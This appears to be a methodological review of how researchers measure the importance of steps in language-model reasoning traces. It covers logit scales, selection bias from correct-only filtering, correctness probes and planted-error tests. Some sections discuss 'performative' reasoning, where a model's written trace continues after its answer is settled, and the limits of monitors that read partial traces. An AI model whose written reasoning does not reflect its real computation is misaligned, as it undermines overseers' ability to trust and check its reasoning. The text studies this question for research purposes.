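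Comparing how step types rank is a better way to look for a real difference. On the harder datasets, the ranking was largely stable across the three model sizes, with expressions of doubt and self-checks most often consequential in correct responses. GSM8K was the exception. For example, in the model with extended reasoning, steps that express doubt ranked first in correct responses on both AIME sets, but calculations ranked first on GSM8K. A compressed scale cannot reverse the order of two steps that start from the same probability, but it can reverse the order of the averages for two step types if one type tends to occur later in the trace, when the answer is nearly settled. GSM8K also supplied only 30 problems, and most of its consequential steps led towards wrong answers, as expected when failures are rare. Its ranking for correct responses therefore rests on few cases, so the exception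 is only weak evidence that the model reasons differently on easy problems.

It is hard to tell how important a step is from its wording. Du and colleagues trained other models to find consequential steps from the text and scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards finding many such steps with few false alarms. On correct responses from the smallest model, the trained models scored at most 0.10, while a second set of rollouts scored above 0.5. This is consistent with measured importance depending partly on how likely the answer already was, which is hard to see in the text.

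### Necessary steps that score zero

A step can be necessary to a solution and still have no measured importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. The model has to work out each part of the expression, but if it is strong enough to reach the right answer from any point in its trace, every step has an advantage of zero.

This can happen because the model almost always writes the step. Suppose it does so 99% of the time, and its success rate is 95% with the step and 20% with anything else in its place. Before the step, the success rate is already 94.25%, because the step is almost certain to follow. The step's advantage is therefore only 0.75 percentage points, although it raises the success rate by 75 points compared with the alternatives. Du and colleagues show that, in general, the difference from the alternatives equals the advantage divided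 by the probability that the model writes something else. The filter in counterfactual importance is meant for such cases, but here only about one rollout in a hundred would pass it.

A step can also score zero because the model has several routes to the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. At 90 points where it already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer instead. When they forced the model to answer at once, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue, it usually recovered and was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the sentence. Compression near 100% can't explain so small a loss, because a drop of one logit from 94.4% would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss ends at 3.6 points.

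Much of a correct trace may be dispensable in this sense. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), four reasoning models could be made to stop with more than 60% of the steps in a typical correct trace remaining and still give the right answer. On MATH-500, the share of steps that could be cut fell as problems got harder, but was still 46 to 85% at the hardest level.

Du and colleagues also created overdetermined answers on purpose. They gave the smallest model 100 anecdotes whose authors had been judged in the wrong by an online community, and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. When they added a sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, this fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The model may have stopped relying on its reasoning, or the reasoning may have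 had the same influence as before, but on an answer that the hint had already made nearly certain. Advantage is close to zero in both cases.

The same problem arises inside the network. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, the bottle still breaks when one throw is stopped. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers miss components for this reason when they switch them off one at a time, and that discarding components with small effects makes the problem worse. He describes a possible case in which two neurons together push a third onto the flat upper part of a logistic curve.

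Measuring in logits can show whether components that look redundant really are. Suppose that two components each add 4 to the logit of an answer that would otherwise have a probability of 50%. The probability is 99.97% with both and 98.2% with one. Removing either lowers the probability by less than two points, while removing both lowers it by 50, so each looks redundant. In logits, removing either one takes away 4 of the 8 they add together, so their contributions are simply additive. If they were truly redundant, removing one would leave the logit unchanged too. Mueller concedes that most joint causes in networks are probably additive, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Backup heads, which become active when another head fails, are a documented exception. They replace only part of what is lost, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim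 and Nanda cite, so removing the original head usually still has a measurable effect. Patching from a clean run into a corrupted one can reveal both components, because either is enough to restore the answer.

Du and colleagues don't consider the zeros a flaw, since a step that leaves the expected outcome unchanged doesn't help predict the outcome. They argue that advantage is most informative at the edge of a model's ability, where outcomes vary and researchers most need to explain them. This holds for finding out why one attempt succeeded and another failed, but not for learning which steps produce the answer.

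### What a change of scale can settle

If logistic compression fully explains the peak, a step's effect in logits should be about the same on easy and intermediate items. Suppose that removing a planning sentence lowers the success rate on intermediate items from 73% to 50%, a loss of 1 logit. On items that the model solves 90% of the time without the sentence, an effect of the same size would raise the success rate to 96% when the sentence is included. If researchers instead find 91%, the effect on those items is only about 0.1 logits, and compression can't explain why it is smaller.

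The test requires many more rollouts near the ends of the scale. The standard error of a logit estimated from n rollouts is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)), where p(1−p) is the Fisher information from one attempt. Matching the precision available at 50% takes about five times as many rollouts at 95% and 25 times as many at 99%. At 0 and 100% the logit is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but then the result depends on the number of rollouts. An item solved in 50 out of 50 rollouts gets a logit of 4.6, and one solved in 500 out of 500 gets 6.9, even if the model would never fail either. Going from 49 to 50 successes out of 50 also raises the adjusted logit more than going from 25 to 37. Researchers who study single-token answers avoid this problem by reading the logits directly from the network.

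The logit is also only one possible scale. Suppose a self-check halves the failure rate on every item. Success rises from 50% to 75% on one item and from 95% to 97.5% on another, a gain of 1.1 logits on the first and 0.7 on the second. The check therefore appears to have a smaller effect on the easier item when measured in logits, but its effect on the logarithm of the failure rate is the same for both.

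Psychologists have discussed this problem since the 1970s. In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a step's effect depends on an item's difficulty. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines a memory experiment in which recall falls faster between 5 and 20 seconds under one condition than under another. Whether people forget faster under the first condition depends on how the quality of a memory translates into the probability of recalling it. Loftus draws four possible curves, of which two preserve the difference in forgetting, one removes it and one reverses it. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like the logistic function, doesn't help settle the question. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisit the argument with examples from research on forgetting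 and ageing. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, extend the warning to right-or-wrong outcomes and to scales with a floor or ceiling.

Some interactions remain under every change of scale that preserves order. If a planning sentence raises the success rate on intermediate items and lowers it on easy ones, no such change can make the two effects equal. The same is true if it raises the rate on intermediate items and leaves it at exactly 90% on easy ones, because equal rates stay equal on any scale. In practice, researchers can show only that an effect is close to zero, so they need enough rollouts to rule out the small change expected from compression. Loftus also assumed that no true rate was exactly 0 or 1, so the argument does not cover items that the model solves in every rollout both with and without the sentence.

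## What conditioning on correct or balanced outcomes does to an estimate

A selection rule can change which traces enter an average, and a better scale does not correct for that. For example, an estimate of how often a model checks its own work may differ depending on whether it uses all of the model's traces or only the correct ones. A short formula gives the size of the difference.

### The selection gap

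Let A equal 1 when a trace has the property under study and 0 otherwise, and let C equal 1 when its answer is correct. Over all traces, the property has frequency E[A]. Among correct traces, its frequency is E[AC]/P(C=1), the share of traces that are correct and have the property divided by the share that are correct. Since Cov(A,C) = E[AC] − E[A]P(C=1), the selection gap is

E[AC]/P(C=1) − E[A] = Cov(A,C)/P(C=1).

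Pan and Pan derive this identity, which holds regardless of why A and C are related. For example, in their largest experiment, they gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the language model GLM-5.3 and recorded whether it solved each one (C) and whether its answer changed as it should when they edited the problem (A).

| | Answer changed correctly | Answer did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 299 | 216 | 515 |
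| Original not solved | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The answer changed correctly on 50.7% of all problems and on 58.1% of the solved ones (299 of 515). The covariance between changing correctly and being solved is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379. Dividing it by the solve rate, 0.515, gives the gap of 7.4 percentage points.

The gap also equals the share of traces that the filter removes, multiplied by the difference in frequency between the kept and the removed traces. Here that is 0.485 × (58.1 − 42.9), again 7.4 points. Correct-only filtering therefore has little effect when a model is almost always right. On the two-names task, where GPT-2 small fails on less than 1% of prompts, the filter can change the frequency of any property by at most one point. On a benchmark that a model solves 20% of the time, it could change the frequency by up to 80 points.

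The derivation holds for any inclusion rule C, not just correctness. For an intermediate band, C equals 1 when an item's success rate lies in the band. The gap is positive if the property is most common at intermediate success rates. If the property becomes steadily more or less common as success rate rises, the sign of the gap depends on the rest of the pool.

The invented pool from earlier has 800 items with a 90% success rate, 100 with 50% and 100 with 5%. If the model expresses doubt in 20%, 50% and 80% of its traces on these three groups, then 29% of traces over the whole pool express doubt. Keeping only the intermediate band gives 50%, which is 21 points too high. Keeping only correct traces gives 22%, which is 7 points too low, assuming that doubt is equally common in right and wrong attempts at any one item. If the pool instead had 800 items at 5% and 100 at 90%, the true figure would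 be 71%, and the band's 50% would be 21 points too low. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different rates of doubt just because they used different filters or benchmarks.

### Difficulty and collider bias

The covariance in this example comes entirely from difficulty. Harder items produce more doubt and more wrong answers, so doubt and wrong answers tend to occur together even though doubt has no effect on the answer. Researchers can remove this kind of gap by comparing items of equal difficulty.

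Correct traces still come from both easier and harder problems, so keeping only those traces does not have the same effect. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) relates the difficulty of programming problems to how direct a path a model's internal states take as it reasons. In reasoning models, the relation persisted among correct traces and, more weakly, among incorrect ones. The paper treats this as a supplementary check because difficulty still varies with correctness inside each group.

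A different problem, collider bias, arises when two things both influence whether a case enters the sample. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The tosses are independent, but if the bell rings and one coin is tails, the other must be heads. The two coins are therefore negatively correlated among the tosses that ring the bell.

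A model might work out the answer in half of its attempts and, independently, recall it from training data in half. If it is right whenever it does either, three-quarters of its attempts succeed. Among these, it works out the answer in every attempt without recall but in only half of those with recall. A researcher who looks only at right answers would conclude that recall displaces reasoning, and would put the share of attempts that involve reasoning at 67% instead of 50%. Sorting items by difficulty would not help, because every item here is equally hard. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a confounder, such as difficulty, can bias a comparison when researchers do not condition on it, whereas a collider, such as correctness, can bias it when they do.

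The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the two causes affect selection. Munafò and colleagues simulated a health study that recruits about 500,000 volunteers from 9 million people. An outcome and a trait linked to a genetic score both affected who volunteered, and the simulation tested whether this created a false association between the score and the outcome. With moderate effects on volunteering and a score that explained 1% of the variation in the trait, 89 of 100 simulated studies found no clear association. With stronger effects and a score that explained 4%, all 100 found one. Even then, the false association was tiny and detectable mainly because the sample was so large. A model's route to an answer probably affects correctness far more than a person's health affects volunteering, so keeping only correct answers could produce larger distortions.

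### What Pan and Pan measured

Some of the 18 papers that Pan and Pan reviewed used correct-only filtering in one analysis but not in another. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, applied it to the Putnam problems but not to their comparison of paired questions. Several others used the filter only to choose training data, illustrative examples or outputs for human raters. Those uses do not introduce a selection gap into measurements that the researchers then make on all traces.

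To measure the gap directly, Pan and Pan needed a property they could score on both right and wrong answers. They generated arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, and wrote a program that replaces one intermediate value and recalculates the answer. Each model received the original and edited problems as separate prompts, and "complied" if it gave the recalculated answer to the edited one. Pan and Pan tested four models from the Chinese developers ZhipuAI and DeepSeek.

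| Model | Problems | Originals solved | Compliance, all | Compliance, solved only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

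All four gaps are positive, and the last two are individually significant. In a pooled analysis, the odds of compliance were 1.70 times as high on solved problems as on unsolved ones, and the association remained significant no matter which one model Pan and Pan left out.

Difficulty accounts for part of the gap. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the problems with a single editable operation and 30% of those with eleven. Its compliance was 92% on the single-operation problems and between 32% and 55% on problems with three or more. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by number of operations and split the covariance into between-group and within-group parts. For GLM-5.3, the between-group part was 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8% (interval 27% to 69%). This share reflects an association with operation count and does not isolate the effect of difficulty. When they grouped the same problems by how far the edit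 moved the right answer, the share was 26.6%. Reweighting the solved problems by operation count removed between 23% and 34% of the gap.

The rest has no established cause. To test for shortcuts, Pan and Pan added a suggested answer to the problems. The suggestion was right about 70% of the time, and they found no case of a model using it when the wording was neutral. Their detector would have missed a model that copied a correct suggestion without mentioning it, so collider bias remains possible.

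They had also calculated how large the gap should be if shortcuts caused it. The calculation assumes that a model complies exactly when it relies on its reasoning, that its reasoning always gives the right answer, and that the remaining right answers come from shortcuts. The predicted gaps were 6 to 12 times the measured ones. The assumptions cannot hold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it complied on more problems than it solved, so the implied share of shortcuts is negative.

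Under the same theory, keeping only correct answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In one simulated pair, the first model had 70% compliance overall but 31% on its correct answers, while the second had 45% overall and 50% on its correct answers. This example assumes that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds once in a thousand attempts. When Pan and Pan raised that rate to 5%, the share of simulated models that overtook a more compliant one fell from 40.6% to 3.6%. These results therefore give little reason to expect reversals in practice.

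The experiment shows that correct-only filtering can shift an estimate by several points, but its measure of faithfulness is weak. A model complies by solving a second version of the problem, and a model that solves one version will tend to solve the other whether or not its written reasoning produced the answer. All the nonzero gaps also come from arithmetic. On Boolean circuits, GLM-5.3 was right 99.5% of the time and the gap was zero, which follows from the formula because there was almost nothing to filter out.

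### Balanced traces as a case-control study

In a case-control study, epidemiologists recruit fixed numbers of people with and without a disease and ask how many in each group had some exposure. This method is efficient when the disease is rare. But Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006) point out in *Authors' Reply* that such a study cannot directly estimate the risk of disease in people with or without the exposure, and can estimate only the odds ratio. Outcome-balanced traces have the same structure, with correct answers as the cases and the behaviour under study as the exposure.

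If a model has a 25% success rate and rereads the question in 60% of its correct traces and 20% of its incorrect ones, it rereads the question in 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% of its traces overall. In a sample of half correct and half incorrect traces, the frequency is 40%.

| | All traces | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with rereading | 30% | 40% |
| Rereading among correct traces | 60% | 60% |
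| Rereading among incorrect traces | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate with rereading | 50% | 75% |
| Success rate without rereading | 14% | 33% |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 6 |

Balancing doesn't change comparisons between correct and incorrect traces, such as the 40-point difference in how often they include rereading. It does change how much more often the model succeeds when it rereads, which is usually the comparison readers care about. That difference is 36 points among all traces and 42 in the balanced sample. The odds ratio stays the same because comparing the odds of rereading by outcome gives the same ratio as comparing the odds of success by rereading. The odds of rereading are 1.5 among correct traces and 0.25 among incorrect ones, a ratio of 6. Anyone who knows the model's original success rate can also use the balanced sample to calculate how often the model rereads across all traces, as in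 the calculation of the 30% figure.

Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect trace from each problem. This balancing affects the average importance of a sentence type more than the ranking of types. If planning sentences have a higher average importance than calculations in both correct and incorrect traces, they will also have a higher average in any mixture of the two, provided each trace counts equally. The ranking could depend on the mixture only if it differed between correct and incorrect traces.

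Taking both traces from the same problem also makes the design matched. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical studies, explains that ignoring individual matching in the analysis usually pulls the odds ratio towards 1. For example, suppose the model draws a diagram in 90% of correct and 75% of incorrect traces on 100 geometry problems, and in 25% and 10% on 100 algebra problems. The odds ratio is 3 for each subject. When the two subjects are pooled, 57.5% of correct and 42.5% of incorrect traces have a diagram, and the odds ratio is only 1.8. The matched analysis uses only the pairs in which exactly one trace has a diagram. On average, the correct trace has the diagram in 45 of these pairs and the incorrect trace in 15, which gives an odds ratio of 3 again.

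Matching also prevents researchers from assessing the effect of the matched factor, according to *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*. If a sample contains one success and one failure from every problem, the success rate in the sample is the same for every problem, so the sample cannot show how difficulty affects success.

### Comparing traces of the same problem

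The best reason to select problems with mixed outcomes is that they allow matching, in which correct and incorrect traces are compared within the same problem, so differences between problems can't affect the comparison. If a model writes longer traces and makes more errors on hard problems, long traces will look harmful in a pooled sample even if length has no effect on correctness.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared traces within each question. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. They subtracted the question's average length from each trace's length, did the same for correctness, and correlated the differences. For most models, shorter traces were more often right. The share of steps in branches that the model later abandoned was a better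 predictor, and it correlated negatively with correctness in every model on both sets of questions. These correlations do not establish that abandoned branches cause errors, since a model may abandon more branches because the attempt is already going badly. Feng and colleagues therefore also removed the failed branches from incorrect traces, and accuracy rose when the model continued from the edited versions.

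One study dropped every problem on which all 16 attempts had the same outcome. A within-problem comparison needs both successes and failures, so it selects problems with intermediate success rates even when the researcher sets no band. If the analysis compares every success with every failure, problems near 50% count most. A problem with 8 successes in 16 attempts supplies 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, one with 15 successes supplies 15, and one with 16 supplies none.

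The associations in Feng and colleagues' data were most consistent on harder mathematics problems and mixed on easier ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports a related pattern for trace length. On partly solvable questions, accuracy peaked when a trace was about as long as the average correct trace for that question, or slightly shorter. On easy questions accuracy was high at almost every length, and on the hardest it was low at every length. When the success rate is near 0% or 100%, accuracy has little room to vary with length, so the lack of variation on easy questions does not show that length is irrelevant to how the model solves them.

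### Probes that predict correctness

Comparing traces within the same problem can change what a correctness probe appears to show. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes to predict from the first tokens of a trace whether its answer would be right. After four tokens the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84, which David interpreted as the model's internal assessment of its own chances. The data contained one trace for each of 1,500 MATH problems, half from the benchmark's easy levels and half from its hard ones. One of the two models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half. At those rates, a predictor given only the half each problem came from would reach about 0.77. Within the halves, the probes scored 0.77 and 0.72, so they detected more than which half a problem came from, but they could still have been detecting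 differences in difficulty between problems in the same half.

Bulut shows why such a design cannot settle the matter. AUROC compares successful attempts with failed ones, and if a share λ of these pairs come from the same problem, then

AUROC(pooled) = λ AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) AUROC(between).

A predictor that uses only the question gives all attempts at a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one trace per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC does not compare attempts at the same problem.

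The probe that Bulut rebuilt scored 0.849 across problems, based on eight attempts at each of 128 problems. It scored 0.496 within problems, based on 256 attempts at each of 22 of those problems, which accounted for 94% of the failures. Within problems, the probe was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. Its pooled score also fell to about 0.55 after 32 tokens, which suggests that it had mostly detected traces of the question that faded as the model wrote.

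A probe trained on pooled data might miss a real signal because difficulty is easier to learn. Bulut therefore trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average activation. It reached 0.556 at token 32, slightly but detectably above chance. Probes trained on one problem at a time did much better on three of the 22 problems, scoring 0.78 to 0.92 at token four, so some failures can be recognized from the start. Such failures are rare, since these three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of the three, failed attempts were at most a quarter of the usual length, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

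Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clearer signal when comparing answers to the same question. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, which passes each token through the same layers four times, on synthetic logic questions. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Across 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A language model trained to judge the same opening text did about as well, which means much of the information was in the text itself. The difference from Bulut's result may be due to the task or to the longer excerpt, since 48 tokens can cover much of a short logical argument. On the grade-school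 problems of GSM8K, where the model is right about 95% of the time, Kirin had too few failures to reach a conclusion.

Probes that read a finished trace face another difficulty, because the label "incorrect" covers several kinds of failure. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used rollouts to separate problems beyond the model's ability, attempts ruined by a single step, and near misses that could still have succeeded at every point tested. The paper's probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using only text features. In the larger of the two models, the probe wrongly classified as correct 47% of the near misses, 81% of the ruined attempts, and about 81% of the attempts at problems beyond the model's ability. A probe that measured only difficulty should have caught failures on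 those too-hard problems most easily. A second probe, trained differently on the same internal states, tended to score the ruined attempts below the near misses, whereas the first scored them above.

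## Whether findings hold on items the model solves easily

Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences strongly influenced the answer on problems that their model solved 25 to 75% of the time. A model might not need such sentences on easier problems, because it could give the answer before writing anything. Researchers have tested this by checking how early in a reasoning trace they can recover the final answer, and by planting an error in the trace to see whether the answer changes. Both tests suggest that written reasoning matters less on easy benchmarks, but easiness may not be the reason, because most of these studies compare benchmarks that also differ in subject matter or format.

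### Recovering the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They tested them on 528 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly require recall, and 157 harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Both benchmarks offer four options per question. Boppana and colleagues cut each trace at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from the text up to the cut:

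- An attention probe combines the activations from all tokens so far, having learned which ones to weight most.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at the cut and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, here the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and names the option it seems to favour, or declines to answer if the text gives no indication.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it already has. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

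To summarize this contrast, they compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace.

| Model and benchmark | Slope difference, probe and monitor | Slope difference, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences in slope, so a probe that stayed 20 percentage points more accurate than the monitor throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore does not prove that the text revealed everything the probe could detect. The contrast between benchmarks is also much weaker for GPT-OSS than for R1.

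Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining. For R1, the probes' average accuracy over the trace was 88% on MMLU and 68% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of that drop may come from poor transfer, but forced answering, which requires no training, shows the same contrast.

They also ran four smaller models, distilled from R1, on the MMLU questions. This holds the questions fixed and varies how hard they are for the model. With the smallest, at 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. With the full R1, it was accurate almost immediately. The curves for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar, so the trend depends mostly on the smallest model and the full R1.

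In *Thought Anchors*, sentences that expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step were among the most important. Boppana and colleagues counted similar steps, in which the model backtracks, has a sudden realization or reconsiders. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 2.0 such steps per 100 reasoning steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. The paper's abstract says that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a twofold difference is much weaker evidence. R1 still sometimes changed course in its text while the probe's confidence stayed high. A sentence that expresses doubt may therefore matter on an uncertain problem but have little effect on an easy one.

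For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common shortly after a jump in the probe's confidence, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the window size.

### What an early answer means

A probe that recovers an answer may be detecting the option the model is about to mention, rather than one it has settled on, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They probed Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic reasoning problems just before it first named a wrong option. One probe identified the upcoming option 97% of the time, while a second probe of the same design identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance.

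This problem probably doesn't explain the MMLU result. When Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, the probe recovered the model's final answer more easily than the next option the trace mentioned. Even before the trace mentioned any option, the probe was 40 points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12%, so it was not simply solving the questions itself.

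Forced answers are more direct evidence than probes because they show what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning. The two methods can give different results. In the arithmetic experiments of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read information about carried digits from the prompt onwards, but the model's forced answers usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

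In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the answer token's associated direction from the activations changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, and in up to 55% for a larger model on a logic benchmark. The models evidently use this direction, but they presumably also need it to write the final answer, so the experiment does not show that an early preference decided the outcome.

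### Planting an error in the trace

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed the written reasoning instead. They took traces that had at least three steps and a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In one example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. In the altered step, she buys 7 more and has 12. The model may continue with 8, point out the error, or use 12. Jia and Mu count the error as carried through if the final answer is wrong.

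They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Besides GSM8K and MMLU, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting fallacies.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |
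| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors in the written reasoning carry through to the answer more often on benchmarks where the model is less accurate. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning doesn't constrain the answer on easy tasks but begins to do so as tasks become harder for the model.

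DeepSeek's errors carry through less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, so its rates do not follow the same order of benchmarks. Jia and Mu call this non-monotonic in accuracy, but DeepSeek was also more accurate on MMLU, so its errors do carry through more often where it is less accurate. The result therefore fits their claim about model-relative difficulty better than they suggest. It is still hard to interpret, because a filter for longer traces left out many easy multiple-choice questions and DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K is far below the roughly 85% in public benchmarks.

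The experiment doesn't show that the written reasoning is "decorative". A model that recovers from a planted error can still read the question and the earlier steps, and it may redo the calculation in the text that follows. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this continued writing produced the recovery. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures how far the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

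### Difficulty or type of task

Jia and Mu planted different kinds of errors in different benchmarks, which weakens the comparison across them. On GSM8K they changed numbers or arithmetic operations, and on the other benchmarks they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. They therefore ran the missing combinations of error type and task on Gemma, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task.

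| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of both kinds carry through more often on the harder task. Numerical errors also do so on Llama, where the rate is about 12% on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. How much the number was changed made little difference. The harder task raises the rate by 61 points for numerical errors but only 12 for false claims, so the type of error matters a great deal on that task.

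In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance, a measure of how well the regression fits the data, and the type of error accounts for 0.8%. However, the regression measures difficulty by ranking four groups of tasks: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic. Any other property that increases in the same order would be counted as difficulty.

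Results across models suggest that properties of the task, and not only the model's accuracy, affect how often errors carry through. Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard and Llama on GSM8K have similar accuracies, 58% and 55%, but errors carry through in 41% of cases for Gemma and 12% for Llama. On GSM8K the rate is at most 12.4% for all three models, although their accuracies range from 38.5% to 86.5%. Perhaps models recover easily on GSM8K because the question still contains all the numbers they need.

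Grading errors also exaggerate the differences. Two human annotators reviewed 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the automatic rule had marked as carrying the error through, and found that 40% had reached the right answer. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three benchmarks, the annotators found that the error carried through in 0% of those from GSM8K, 15% from MMLU and 24% from BIG-Bench Hard. The benchmarks rank in the same order as under the automatic rule, but the sample is small.

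Jia and Mu consider the comparison between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, since every subject has the same format and the same kinds of planted errors. For Gemma, errors carried through in 7.5% of continuations in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Most of the subjects in between follow the trend. But mathematics and psychology differ in more than difficulty, and the logistic scale alone could produce a similar trend. A planted error that always lowered the log-odds of success by 2 would reduce a 99% success rate to 93% and a 70% success rate to 24%.

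### Keeping only correct answers

Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model first answered correctly, which left 7,691 of 11,390 for Gemma. The filter removed 14% of questions from GSM8K, 25% from MMLU and 42% from BIG-Bench Hard. The rate on the kept questions can differ from the rate on all questions by at most the share removed, so the filter can distort the GSM8K result much less than the others. Even if a planted error changed the answer on every removed GSM8K question, the rate across all GSM8K questions would be only about 17%.

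Jia and Mu acknowledge this imbalance but reply that their main evidence comes from comparisons within one population, such as MMLU, where the filter biases all levels of difficulty in the same direction. These biases can still differ in size, because the filter keeps about 93% of high-school psychology questions and 36% of college mathematics questions.

Selecting items the model answered correctly also keeps lucky guesses, which are much more common in hard subjects. Under Althoubi's assumption that the model either knows an answer or guesses, about 59% of Gemma's correct answers in college mathematics would be lucky guesses, compared with 3% in high-school psychology. If planted errors changed every lucky guess and no known answers, errors would carry through at those same rates, which are close to the measured 52.2% and 7.5%. The explanation fails for subjects of medium difficulty. In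 high-school physics, where accuracy was 67%, it predicts 16%, but the measured rate was 35%.

Guessing could therefore explain much of the result on the hardest items, though not the whole trend. It would also change what the result means, because a model that abandons a guess when the text asserts something else is easily influenced by text, but the guess may not have come from its own written reasoning.

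### Early answers on hard benchmarks

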